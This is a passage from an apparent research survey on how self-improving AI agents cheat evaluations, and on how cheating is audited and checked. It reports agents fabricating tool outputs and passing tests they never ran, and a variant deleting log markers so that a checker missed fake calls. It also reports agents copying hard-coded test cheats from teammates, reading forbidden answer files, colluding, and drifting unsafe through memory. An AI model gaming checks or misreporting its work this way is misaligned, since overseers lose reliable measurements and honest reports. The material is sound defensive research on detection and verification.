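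*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes similar loopholes in AlphaEvolve. One arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at separate points. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere and the evaluator tests it at a thousand points, a candidate can pass while being negative between them. Loopholes also arise when a cheap and unreliable language model is used to judge part of the work.

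Zhang and colleagues found a clear case in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it sometimes made up a command and its output instead of running anything. In one example, it described six passing tests that it had never run. They tried to evolve an agent without this problem, and scored each variant on three coding tasks. The code running each agent added markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. A variant could earn one point per task for avoiding imitations and, if it did, up to one more for using tools in every call.

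Over 150 iterations, the best honest variant averaged 1.67 points. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried measures such as deleting fake tool calls from the model's output. Another variant earned a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker no longer recognized fake tool calls even though the underlying problem remained.

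A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format. A programmer might make the same change to tidy up the log, so the code doesn't show whether the model was trying to fool the checker. Whatever the intent, the perfect score made this variant more likely to be chosen as a parent than an honest one with the same number of offspring.

### Auditing changes to harnesses

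These incidents don't show how often self-improving agents tamper with the code that runs and scores them. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this in the published runs of five systems. They treated all the edits in one iteration as a single harness change and classified each suspicious edit by the part of the process it affected and the obligation it broke.

They distinguish five roles that a piece of harness code can have:

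- Execution: loading, configuring or running a variant.
- Evaluation: turning a variant's output into a measurement or score.
- Selection: accepting, rejecting or choosing variants.
- Recording: saving results, versions and decisions.
- Propagation: passing code, memory or records to later iterations.

The table gives their seven obligations, with invented examples for the bug-fixing agent.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
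|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the claim about its target | The harness counts every repair that compiles as a working repair |
| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened | The harness measures 54% and saves 100% |
| Procedural integrity | Calculations and decisions follow the rules | The agent gets three attempts per bug when the rules allow one |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | The agent reads hidden tests |
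| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their required contents | The agent weakens a test that it must not edit |
| Provenance | Each item has the correct source | A variant takes credit for another variant's results |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | The harness leaves failed repairs out of the average |

For example, the edit that overwrites a variant's accuracy with 1.0 affects recording and violates representational fidelity. The classification doesn't depend on whether an edit helped the variant, so an edit can count as tampering without being an evolutionary cheat.

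Real harness changes don't come with labels, so Wang and colleagues built a test for auditors. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, and had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and seemed to have the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Auditors therefore couldn't find the tampering just by recognizing Sol's style. People checked a subset of the results for quality.

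The auditors had two tasks. In classification, they had to decide whether marked lines in 1,765 samples were tampering. In localization, they had to find the tampering lines in 1,801 samples. Wang and colleagues tested eight prompted language models, a simple text classifier called fastText, and a small model that they trained on separate samples.

| Auditor | Correct on marked lines | Tampering edits found | Benign controls flagged | Cost of both tests |
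|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $266 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $119 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $309 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $172 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $107 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $25 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $5 |
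| fastText | 56.2% | 31.3% | 9.5% | not given |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | none |

Training made the small model find many more tampering edits, mainly because it flagged almost everything. The stronger models were good at recognizing tampering but worse at explaining it. Luna named the correct role for 40.2% of the tampering edits and the correct obligation for 46.0%, with missed edits counted as wrong.

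Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real runs because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. Besides the three systems in the test, they audited ADAS, which searches for agent designs written as code, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne's agents edit their workspaces and shared settings, though the system doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
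|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

The kind of tampering Luna reported also differed between systems. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, and execution code for 42% in ADAS. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the most notable category was recording, at 30%, which fits the case of the missing log markers. These percentages are only a rough guide, because Luna often misnamed the role even when it found the right edit.

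### How many of the findings are real

The flagged rates could be much too high, because one false alarm is enough to flag an entire iteration. Luna flagged 6.3% of the benign control edits. If it made independent errors at that rate, a change with ten benign edits and no tampering would have a 48% chance of a false alarm:

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

By the same calculation, about 15 benign edits per iteration would reproduce the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of 63.1% with no tampering. ADAS would need about 29 and AFlow three. Some of the gap between systems could therefore reflect the size of their changes.

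But false alarms probably aren't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues built the controls to resemble tampering, with the same location and apparent purpose, so Luna probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary edits, such as a change to a search tool. Independent false alarms would also produce about 1.8 findings per iteration at the ADAS flagged rate of 84.6%, but Luna reported only 1.12. Luna could still be making one systematic mistake, such as objecting to the same harmless feature in every change.

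Luna also missed a quarter of the tampering edits in the test, which would make the measured rates too low. An estimate of the true rate has to account for both these misses and the false alarms. Suppose each change in the Darwin Gödel Machine has ten benign edits, and each tampered change has one tampering edit as well. If the false alarm rate is 6.3% per edit, the observed 63.1% would mean that about 39% of changes contain tampering. If the false alarm rate is 2%, about 73% would.

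Wang and colleagues also manually inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes. This is much more informative than further arithmetic because it examines edits that self-improving agents actually wrote. Tampering probably occurs in several of these systems, but the exact percentages and the ranking of the systems are uncertain.

### Tampering in the ancestry of the best agents

Wang and colleagues tested whether tampering survives selection by tracing the ancestors of the best agent in each run and counting the findings still present in its code. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. The published material for ADAS wasn't complete enough to reconstruct its lineages. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still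 present after 80 to 100. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for 20 iterations or fewer, so their agents had much less time to accumulate findings.

These counts show that findings persist, but not that selection favored the tampering. At 1.18 findings per iteration, three average changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine would introduce 3.5 findings. For HyperAgents, five or six average changes would introduce 5.2. A lineage could therefore collect this many findings because nobody removed them, even if none of them raised a score. Biologists call a similar process hitchhiking, in which a useless or mildly harmful gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one. A harness change that contains a better editing tool can also carry a bad logging edit. Harmless edits that Luna wrongly flags stay in the code too, so false alarms accumulate in the same way.

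Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. If tampering helps variants survive, flagged tampering should be more common in the ancestry of the best agents than in lineages that died out. Researchers could also remove the flagged lines from a final agent and score it again. If its score falls while its performance on a careful check stays the same, those lines are probably an evolutionary cheat.

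### Why failures survive after someone detects them

A bad variant can also stay in use after better tests have exposed it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the Darwin Gödel Machine team, identified two reasons in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They started with correct programs that need permission for certain actions, then told language models to edit them repeatedly to make them more efficient or easier to maintain.

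In one example, a program checks its permission before every action. An edit makes it reuse the answer until the version number of its access token changes, which saves repeated checks and passes every test. The service later introduces delegated permission, which somebody else can revoke without changing that number. After a revocation, the edited program keeps acting without permission, while the original stops because it checks every time. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized became unsafe.

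One reason such failures persist is that archives keep old scores. In 48 runs that used the selection code of the Darwin Gödel Machine and another evolutionary system, OpenEvolve, ranking programs by their stored scores picked an unsafe program in 22 runs after 100 iterations. The archive in each of those 22 runs also contained a correct program. In every run, ranking the programs in the same archive by current tests picked one that passed all the original tests.

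The unsafe programs weren't cheats when they earned their scores, and they would lose their advantage if the system rescored them under the new tests. But stored scores could protect a real cheat in the same way. If the designers fix a test that accepted canned answers, a variant that exploited the flaw keeps its place until they rescore it. Shah and Kathrotia similarly recommend retesting archived harnesses whenever safety rules change.

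The second reason is a common rule that when every new proposal fails, the system keeps running the current program, even if that program has failed too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave 42 failed programs to each of two editors, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Claude Sonnet model. In 6 of Sol's cases and 8 of Claude's, both new proposals also failed. In all 14 cases, the system stayed unsafe when it kept the current program and became safe again when it returned to the original one.

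Which program is edited next also matters. In another experiment, editors that kept revising the failed program still had 14 unsafe programs out of 42 after six generations, compared with only one for editors that started again from the original. The advantage of restarting varied by editor, and one model repaired its programs either way. A failed program may contain assumptions that a weaker editor doesn't notice, such as that a permission stays valid until the version number changes.

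But checking only the parent, the program that supplies the next edit, doesn't keep unsafe programs out of use. In one comparison, this check removed every unsafe parent but left the number of unsafe programs in use unchanged, at 132 of the 432 checked after the rules changed. Checking the program that would run reduced that number to zero on the original tests.

These remedies didn't require giving up useful improvements. In the main experiment, two methods ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests. One tested every candidate in full, and the other returned to an earlier program that still passed.

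However, all these experiments began with a correct program, and most self-improving agents don't have one to return to. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, for instance, failed 80% of its SWE-bench tasks. The results also depend on the tests. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried combinations of events that the original tests didn't cover, 6 of the 48 programs chosen by current scores were still unsafe.

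## How cheating passes from one agent to another

Selection spreads a cheat to the descendants of the agent that first used it. A cheat can also spread to unrelated agents, because agents that share work read each other's and may imitate it. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. He fixed the design, sample size and predictions of each experiment in advance.

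### The faulty test and the shared record

Agents got the kind of programming problem described earlier, in which one visible test expects a wrong answer. Suppose the problem is to add two numbers, and one test expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. A correct program fails that test. An agent can pass it by adding a line that returns 6 when the inputs are 2 and 3, but the instructions forbade this.

Vaid counted the cheats with an automatic detector, then had language models read the flagged code without telling them which condition it came from. A general formula that happened to fit all the tests did not count as a cheat.

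In the team experiments, each agent could also open a shared record of the code its teammates submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, the record labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Every correct program was therefore labeled "rejected", and the only accepted programs were cheats or formulas that passed by luck.

### The first cheats

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to imitate. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

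In the direct test of this explanation, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated with the sentence and 4 of 68 (6%) cheated without it. But the first group worked alone and the second worked in teams, so the sentence was not the only difference between them. In other results, 7% of lone agents cheated without the sentence and 33% of team agents cheated with it. These figures come from three experiments with somewhat different problems, but the sentence clearly mattered much more than being in a team.

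### After a teammate cheats

In the later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced their own records. If agents cheated independently at the first-round rate of 33%, a team of 16 would almost always contain at least one cheat. A team with an entirely honest record may therefore have had a problem where cheating was harder or less tempting, so its members would have cheated less anyway.

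Vaid avoided this problem in another experiment by writing the record for the agents and varying only the number of accepted cheats in it.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat led most agents to cheat, although the increase for gpt-5.6-luna was much smaller than the jump from 4% to 94% suggests.

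Whether an accepted cheat spread also depended on how it was presented. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that a real agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. Lone agents cheated somewhat more often after seeing a cheat with no named author, and describing it as a teammate's accepted submission made no further difference.

### Permission or method

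Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label "accepted" may suggest to agents that the system tolerates cheating despite the rule. Or the record may just show them how to pass, since no correct program passes but a teammate's code did.

The best evidence that acceptance works as permission is that the acceptance sentence raised cheating even when agents had no cheat to copy. Labels also changed how often agents copied the same code. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for an explicit statement that cheating was allowed, the model's internal activity scored 0.49 for an accepted cheat and 0.35 for the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap a lot,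 so this result adds little evidence.

But permission can't be the full explanation, because 68% is still about ten times the rate among lone agents. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all of these cheats were marked as rejected when 172 agents then saw them, but 59 of those agents still cheated.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Some agents may also have taken the faulty test as a statement of what the user wanted. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, cheating roughly halved for two models, to 44% for gpt-4.1 and 32% for gpt-5.6-terra. For gpt-5.6-luna, it dropped only from 95% to 81%.

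The operator of a shared registry like EvoMap's could stop the spread by withdrawing approval if approval were the only cause, but may also have to remove the code from view if agents learn how to cheat from the code itself. Vaid recommends testing this but hasn't done so.

### Networks and warnings

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

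The planted cheat can't have caused most of the early cheating. In each network, only six of the other 191 agents (about 3%) were next to the planted cheater, yet 11% cheated in the first round after its cheat. Many of these agents may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

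On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even with a planted cheater in each network. That count matches the number of agents in four of the 12 networks over four rounds, so the evidence that cheating spreads through networks seems to come from a single programming problem. If the 2% figure includes agents who worked on the second problem, part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from the difference between the problems.

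Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without them. In a smaller experiment with no labels and one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked less well when the record had already labeled the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabeled cheat.

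### Cheating on the next task

Agents that have copied a cheat may go on to cheat on other tasks. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had also been empty on the first problem.

The effect nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, with rates of 39% and 32%. This suggests that most of the influence came from the conversation itself rather than the notes. Notes that explicitly recommended the cheat might have a larger effect.

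All these results warrant caution. Vaid is the paper's only author and owns equity in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. Most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Because honest code could never pass, the experiments can't show how readily agents copy a cheat when they could succeed honestly.

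### Some models cheat much more than others

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It did cheat in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine agents on ten kinds of work. Its overall cheating rate was the lowest of the nine, at 11%, but in mathematical research it tried to cheat 62% of the time.

Most of the tests include a task the agent must do independently and a clue to a way to cheat. In one, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata names a file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the clue, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. In the mathematics tests, the agent must write an original proof, but the test includes a link to an existing one.

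The table shows three of the ten categories. Its DeepSeek label follows IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, which gives the same overall rate.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
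| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering but always did in knowledge work, so a model's record on coding tasks is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score only means an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

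Some of this behavior could be seen as ordinary research, since a mathematician who finds a relevant proof online would usually read it. Phan and colleagues argue that the context of each task makes it clear that the work should be independent, and that listing every forbidden shortcut would turn the test into one of following instructions. But their results depend on wording. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when one sentence was changed from asking for a win against the best chess algorithms to asking for a demonstration of chess ability against other players.

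Differences between models are smaller in other tests. AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The rates in its hacking exercises ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These models and tasks differ from those in CheatBench, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

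The mix of models in a network affects whether a cheat spreads. Suppose six agents read each piece of work, and a share p of them imitate a cheat when they see one. Each cheat then leads to about 6p new ones in the early rounds, so cheating grows if p is more than 1/6. If half of the readers use a model that never imitates cheats, the other half must imitate more than 1/3 of the cheats they see for cheating to grow, compared with 1/6 when all the readers use the same susceptible model.

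### An agent can learn bad habits from its own history

Agents also imitate their own past work. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. An agent with a memory has many more such examples, and a high rating on one of them can have the same effect as labeling it "accepted".

Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a history of earlier actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In a customer service case, for instance, past refunds might have earned high ratings, and the test was whether the agent would offer a refund nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before at the expense of the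 user or the business. Without the history, no model did so in any of the cases.

The comparison shows that the memory caused the behavior, but Shao and colleagues wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so it doesn't show how often such patterns arise in ordinary use. A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations shows one way they could arise. The agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had fallen sharply. The simulation covered only one kind of service work and used ten test questions at each check, so the timing could easily differ in another run.

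Memory can also do harm without any misleading ratings. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of such requests before it had the memory and 54.4% with it. This is misevolution, but there's no sign that refusing less raised the agent's score, so it doesn't fit the definition of evolutionary cheating.

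Telling agents to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves reduced harmful choices in the invented cases from 71.8% to 51.4% and raised refusals of harmful code from 54.4% to 66.9%. This instruction is easy to add, but it leaves most of the problem in place.

### When experience tips behavior

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that an agent can stop behaving well once enough experience rewards other behavior. In their first experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool or by reasoning alone. Using the tool deducted 0.7 points, and reasoning alone deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent worked through easy problems, where it rarely needed the tool, and then took a test on hard ones with its history in the prompt.

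By the fifth round, an agent using the small model Qwen3-4B had reduced its tool use on hard problems from 45.2% to 24.8%. In a version given extra training that rewarded tool use, tool use fell further, from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, which could be chance, because the published percentages fit a test of 157 problems and it would not be unusual for two runs of that test to differ by about that much.

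The trained agent's new habit lowered its average score on hard problems, with costs subtracted, from about 2.5 to 2.0, so this isn't really reward hacking. The agent had learned a shortcut that made sense on easy problems, then used it on hard ones too. But a scoring rule that used only easy problems would favor the habit and could turn it into an evolutionary cheat.

Han and colleagues also studied groups. Eight agents chose whether to collude, and each could see what everyone had done in earlier rounds. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital rose by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%, while agents who stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore paid on average only if it had more than an even chance of success:

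1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1 when p > ½

When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, it tended to grow over three rounds. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged further attempts, and collusion often fell close to zero. In one game with a threshold of four colluders, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Training against collusion lowered the rate at first, from 76.8% to 35.7% in the best case with a threshold of four, but the rate then climbed again.

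These agents were responding fairly sensibly to evidence about what the others would do. The same kind of evidence led them to stop colluding when it failed, so a bad strategy doesn't necessarily spread when agents can see it. The effects of prior training can also last. In a bargaining experiment, Han and colleagues trained agents to keep pushing a shared value in their assigned direction. These agents rarely broke their role over six rounds, while violations increased among untrained agents using the same model.

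### When the weights change

In all the experiments so far, the model's weights stayed fixed while agents copied cheats or drifted. The agents behaved differently because their prompts contained different text, so starting a clean conversation or emptying the memory can remove most of the effect. Training changes the weights, so emptying the memory doesn't undo its effects.

Shao and colleagues found that models trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two models checked every ten steps over 200 steps of training, safety declined gradually instead of collapsing after one event. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

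*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-training also makes models more likely to follow misleading memories. It used two systems in which a model writes its own problems, solves them and updates its weights using the automatically checked results. In a third version, a separate language model reviewed each stage and added a summary of its criticism to the prompts for later steps. The table shows how often each model resisted the kind of memory-driven reward hacking that Shao and colleagues described.

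| Starting model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

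Five of the six models became less resistant after self-training. This suggests that the two kinds of change can reinforce each other, because training can make a model more likely to copy whatever its memory records as having worked. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 cases, where one case is 2.4 points, so the smaller differences mean little. The drops of nearly 27 points for the two Qwen3 models are much less likely to be due to chance.

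The supervisor matched or beat self-training alone for every model, usually with little effect on coding and mathematics scores. It also did better than the fixed prompt, so repeated feedback seems to help more than general advice alone. Shi and colleagues found that reviewing about 30% to 40% of the material gave most of the benefit on all their measures.

However, the supervisor's instructions describe the failure that this test measures. They define reward hacking as overcompensating to satisfy past preferences, mention unnecessary freebies, and use a refund as an example of something to criticize. The gains may therefore come partly from instructions written for this kind of case. Testing a form of cheating that the instructions don't mention would show how far the protection extends.

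## Checking work by running it again

Safety training and supervision are meant to make agents less likely to cheat. Another approach is to check the work itself, which doesn't require trusting the agent or even knowing which model it uses. On EvoMap, the publisher supplies the test, runs it and reports the result. In independent re-execution, somebody else runs the work and its tests again on a machine the publisher doesn't control. This exposes false reports, but it can't make up for a bad test.

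### One routine and two tests

A web server answers with the code 503 when it temporarily can't handle a request, often because it is overloaded. The usual remedy is to wait and try again. Ye and colleagues use a repair of this kind to explain how EvoMap works. Suppose an agent writes this routine:

```
for attempt = 1, 2, 3:
    answer = send(request)
    if answer ≠ 503: return answer
    if attempt < 3: wait
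return answer
```

The routine sends the request up to three times and stops as soon as it gets a response other than 503. If all three attempts fail, it returns the last 503 so that the calling program can detect the failure.

The publisher could attach a test such as `console.log('ok')`, which prints "ok" without running the routine. A real test might start a fake server that returns a 503 error twice and then sends the page. It passes if the routine returns the page.

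### From having a test to removing the work

Most Genes on EvoMap don't include a test that people can read. When there is one, running it on another machine adds evidence that the publisher reported the result truthfully. If the publisher claimed success without finishing the routine, the fake-server test will fail for everyone else. A second run can also catch an honest mistake, such as a routine that needs a file only the publisher has. But `console.log('ok')` passes on every machine, so rerunning it adds no evidence that the routine works.

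A checker can catch the vacuous test by removing the routine and running the test again. The fake-server test then fails because nothing sends the request, while `console.log('ok')` still passes.

Ye and colleagues used this idea in the sandbox stage of their audit, after a program had searched for known tricks. They listed these tricks after reading 1,000 validation commands. The program ignored text inside quotation marks, so that a command printing "pytest ok" wouldn't count as a test just because it contained the name of a testing tool. The list can't cover tricks that nobody has seen yet, but the sandbox can expose some of them. The sandbox was an isolated container with Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, but without the Capsule.

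This method gives only an upper bound on the number of good tests, because a command can fail in an empty container for unrelated reasons, such as a missing library. A bigger problem is `npm test`, which Ye and colleagues use as an example of a validation command. It runs the test specified in a project file, so it fails in an empty folder whatever the test is. Even if the project's test were just `console.log('ok')`, the Gene would count as legitimate. Ye and colleagues don't report how many Genes use this command.

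A better check would remove only the routine and leave the rest of the project in place. It would also run the test with the routine present, since a test that fails both times is probably broken. The test passes this check only if it succeeds with the routine and fails without it.

Even this is a low standard. A third test could only load the routine and check that it is a function. That test would fail if the routine were missing, but pass if the function did nothing.

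### Breaking the routine on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well a test detects small mistakes. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described it in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test on every mutant. The test "kills" a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant "survives" if the test passes.

Some changes make no difference to what the program does. No test of the program's behavior can kill these equivalent mutants, so the mutation score leaves them out:

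mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here are eight mutants of the retry routine and the results of the fake-server test.

| Change | Effect on the routine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 503 with 500 | It gives up after the first 503 | Killed |
| Replace answer ≠ 503 with answer = 503 | It gives up after the first 503 | Killed |
| Allow only two attempts | It gives up before the page arrives | Killed |
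| Allow four attempts | It sends an extra request if the server stays down | Survives |
| Delete the wait | It contacts the overloaded server again at once | Survives |
| Delete the return inside the loop | It sends every request three times | Survives |
| Return nothing after the last attempt | The calling program doesn't receive the error | Survives |
| Replace attempt < 3 with attempt ≠ 3 | None, because attempt is only ever 1, 2 or 3 | Equivalent |

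The fake-server test kills three of the seven mutants that matter, so it scores 3/7, or about 43%. The vacuous test and the test that only loads the routine both score zero.

The publisher can also use the survivors to decide which tests to add. The mutant that sends every request three times passes the fake-server test because three requests are necessary there anyway. But if the request places an order, the customer gets three orders. A second test could use a server that works immediately and check that it receives exactly one request. A third could use a server that always answers 503 and check that it receives three requests and that the routine returns the error. These two tests raise the score to 6/7, or about 86%. Killing the last mutant requires a test that checks whether the routine waits.

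Equivalent mutants make the score harder to calculate because no program can recognize all of them. If the checker overlooks the one in the table, the first score falls to 3/8, and even a perfect set of tests can reach only 7/8. A person can inspect the surviving mutants by hand, but this takes time.

Running a ten-minute set of tests on each of 1,000 mutants would take about a week on one machine. A random sample of 100 mutants would take under 17 hours, and its score would typically be within about five points of the score from all 1,000.

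If a network ranked work by mutation score, publishers would have a reason to cheat on that too. A test could compare the routine's text with a stored copy and fail if any character differed. It would kill every mutant without running the routine, even if the routine had never worked. A checker can catch this by making harmless changes to the routine, such as renaming a variable, and confirming that the test still passes, as a good test should.

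Mutation testing also can't detect that the publisher forgot to write some code. Some servers include a waiting time with their 503 response, and this routine ignores it. None of the small changes above would expose the omission, because mutation testing only changes code that exists.

The method can evaluate both tests and checkers. Using a related technique, fault seeding, Wang and colleagues planted tampering in harness changes to see how much of it language-model auditors could find.

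### Comparing the record with the actual changes

A good test doesn't verify the other facts a publisher reports. Suppose the publisher of the retry routine claims to have changed five lines in one file. The Hub can't check this claim without a complete version history, which EvoMap doesn't require.

Ye and colleagues suggest checking file changes with Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. Git calculates each version's identifier from its contents and the previous version's identifier, so altering an old version changes all the later identifiers. A checker with the versions before and after an edit can count the changed lines in a fraction of a second.

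However, publishers create their own histories. Someone who wrote 300 lines could save the first 295 as an "earlier version" and present the last five as the edit, and the comparison would confirm the claim of five lines. This is harder when the earlier version was already on the Hub, because the Hub has its own copy. Version histories are much better evidence about edits to published work than about new work.

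### What a proof settles

Unlike a test, which checks particular cases, a formal proof can cover every case that a mathematical model of the program allows. For example, an engineer might prove that the retry routine sends another request whenever the server returns a 503 to the first or second one.

Proofs can also be vacuous. If the engineer's model of the server accidentally leaves out the 503 response, the statement is true of any routine, even one with no retry code, because the situation it describes never arises.

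Vacuity detection finds such cases by changing the statement and trying to prove it again. The original statement has the form:

always (503 on attempt 1 or 2 → another request follows)

The checker replaces the second part with something that can't be true:

always (503 on attempt 1 or 2 → false)

If the second statement also has a proof, then the server in the model never answers 503 to those requests, and the original proof showed nothing about retrying. More generally, a proof is vacuous if some part of the statement makes no difference to whether it holds. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced an efficient method for detecting this in 1997. They reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. The engineers running those checks were trying to find their own mistakes, so vacuous proofs can occur without cheating.

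A valid, non-vacuous proof shows only that the routine satisfies the statement in the model. The model may not match the real server, and the statement may not express the goal. For example, a server might record an order and then return a 503 error because a later step failed. The routine would send the order again, as the statement requires, and the customer would receive the order twice.

The goal can also involve more than one copy of the routine. If 10,000 agents download the routine and a popular server fails, they may all wait the same time and then contact it together, which could keep the server overloaded. A proof about one agent and one server wouldn't reveal this.

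An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can prove that 1 = 1. A proof checker will correctly accept the proof, but it is as useless for checking the routine as `console.log('ok')`. Someone who knows what the routine is for has to write the statement, or at least read it carefully.

### Records, hardware and deposits

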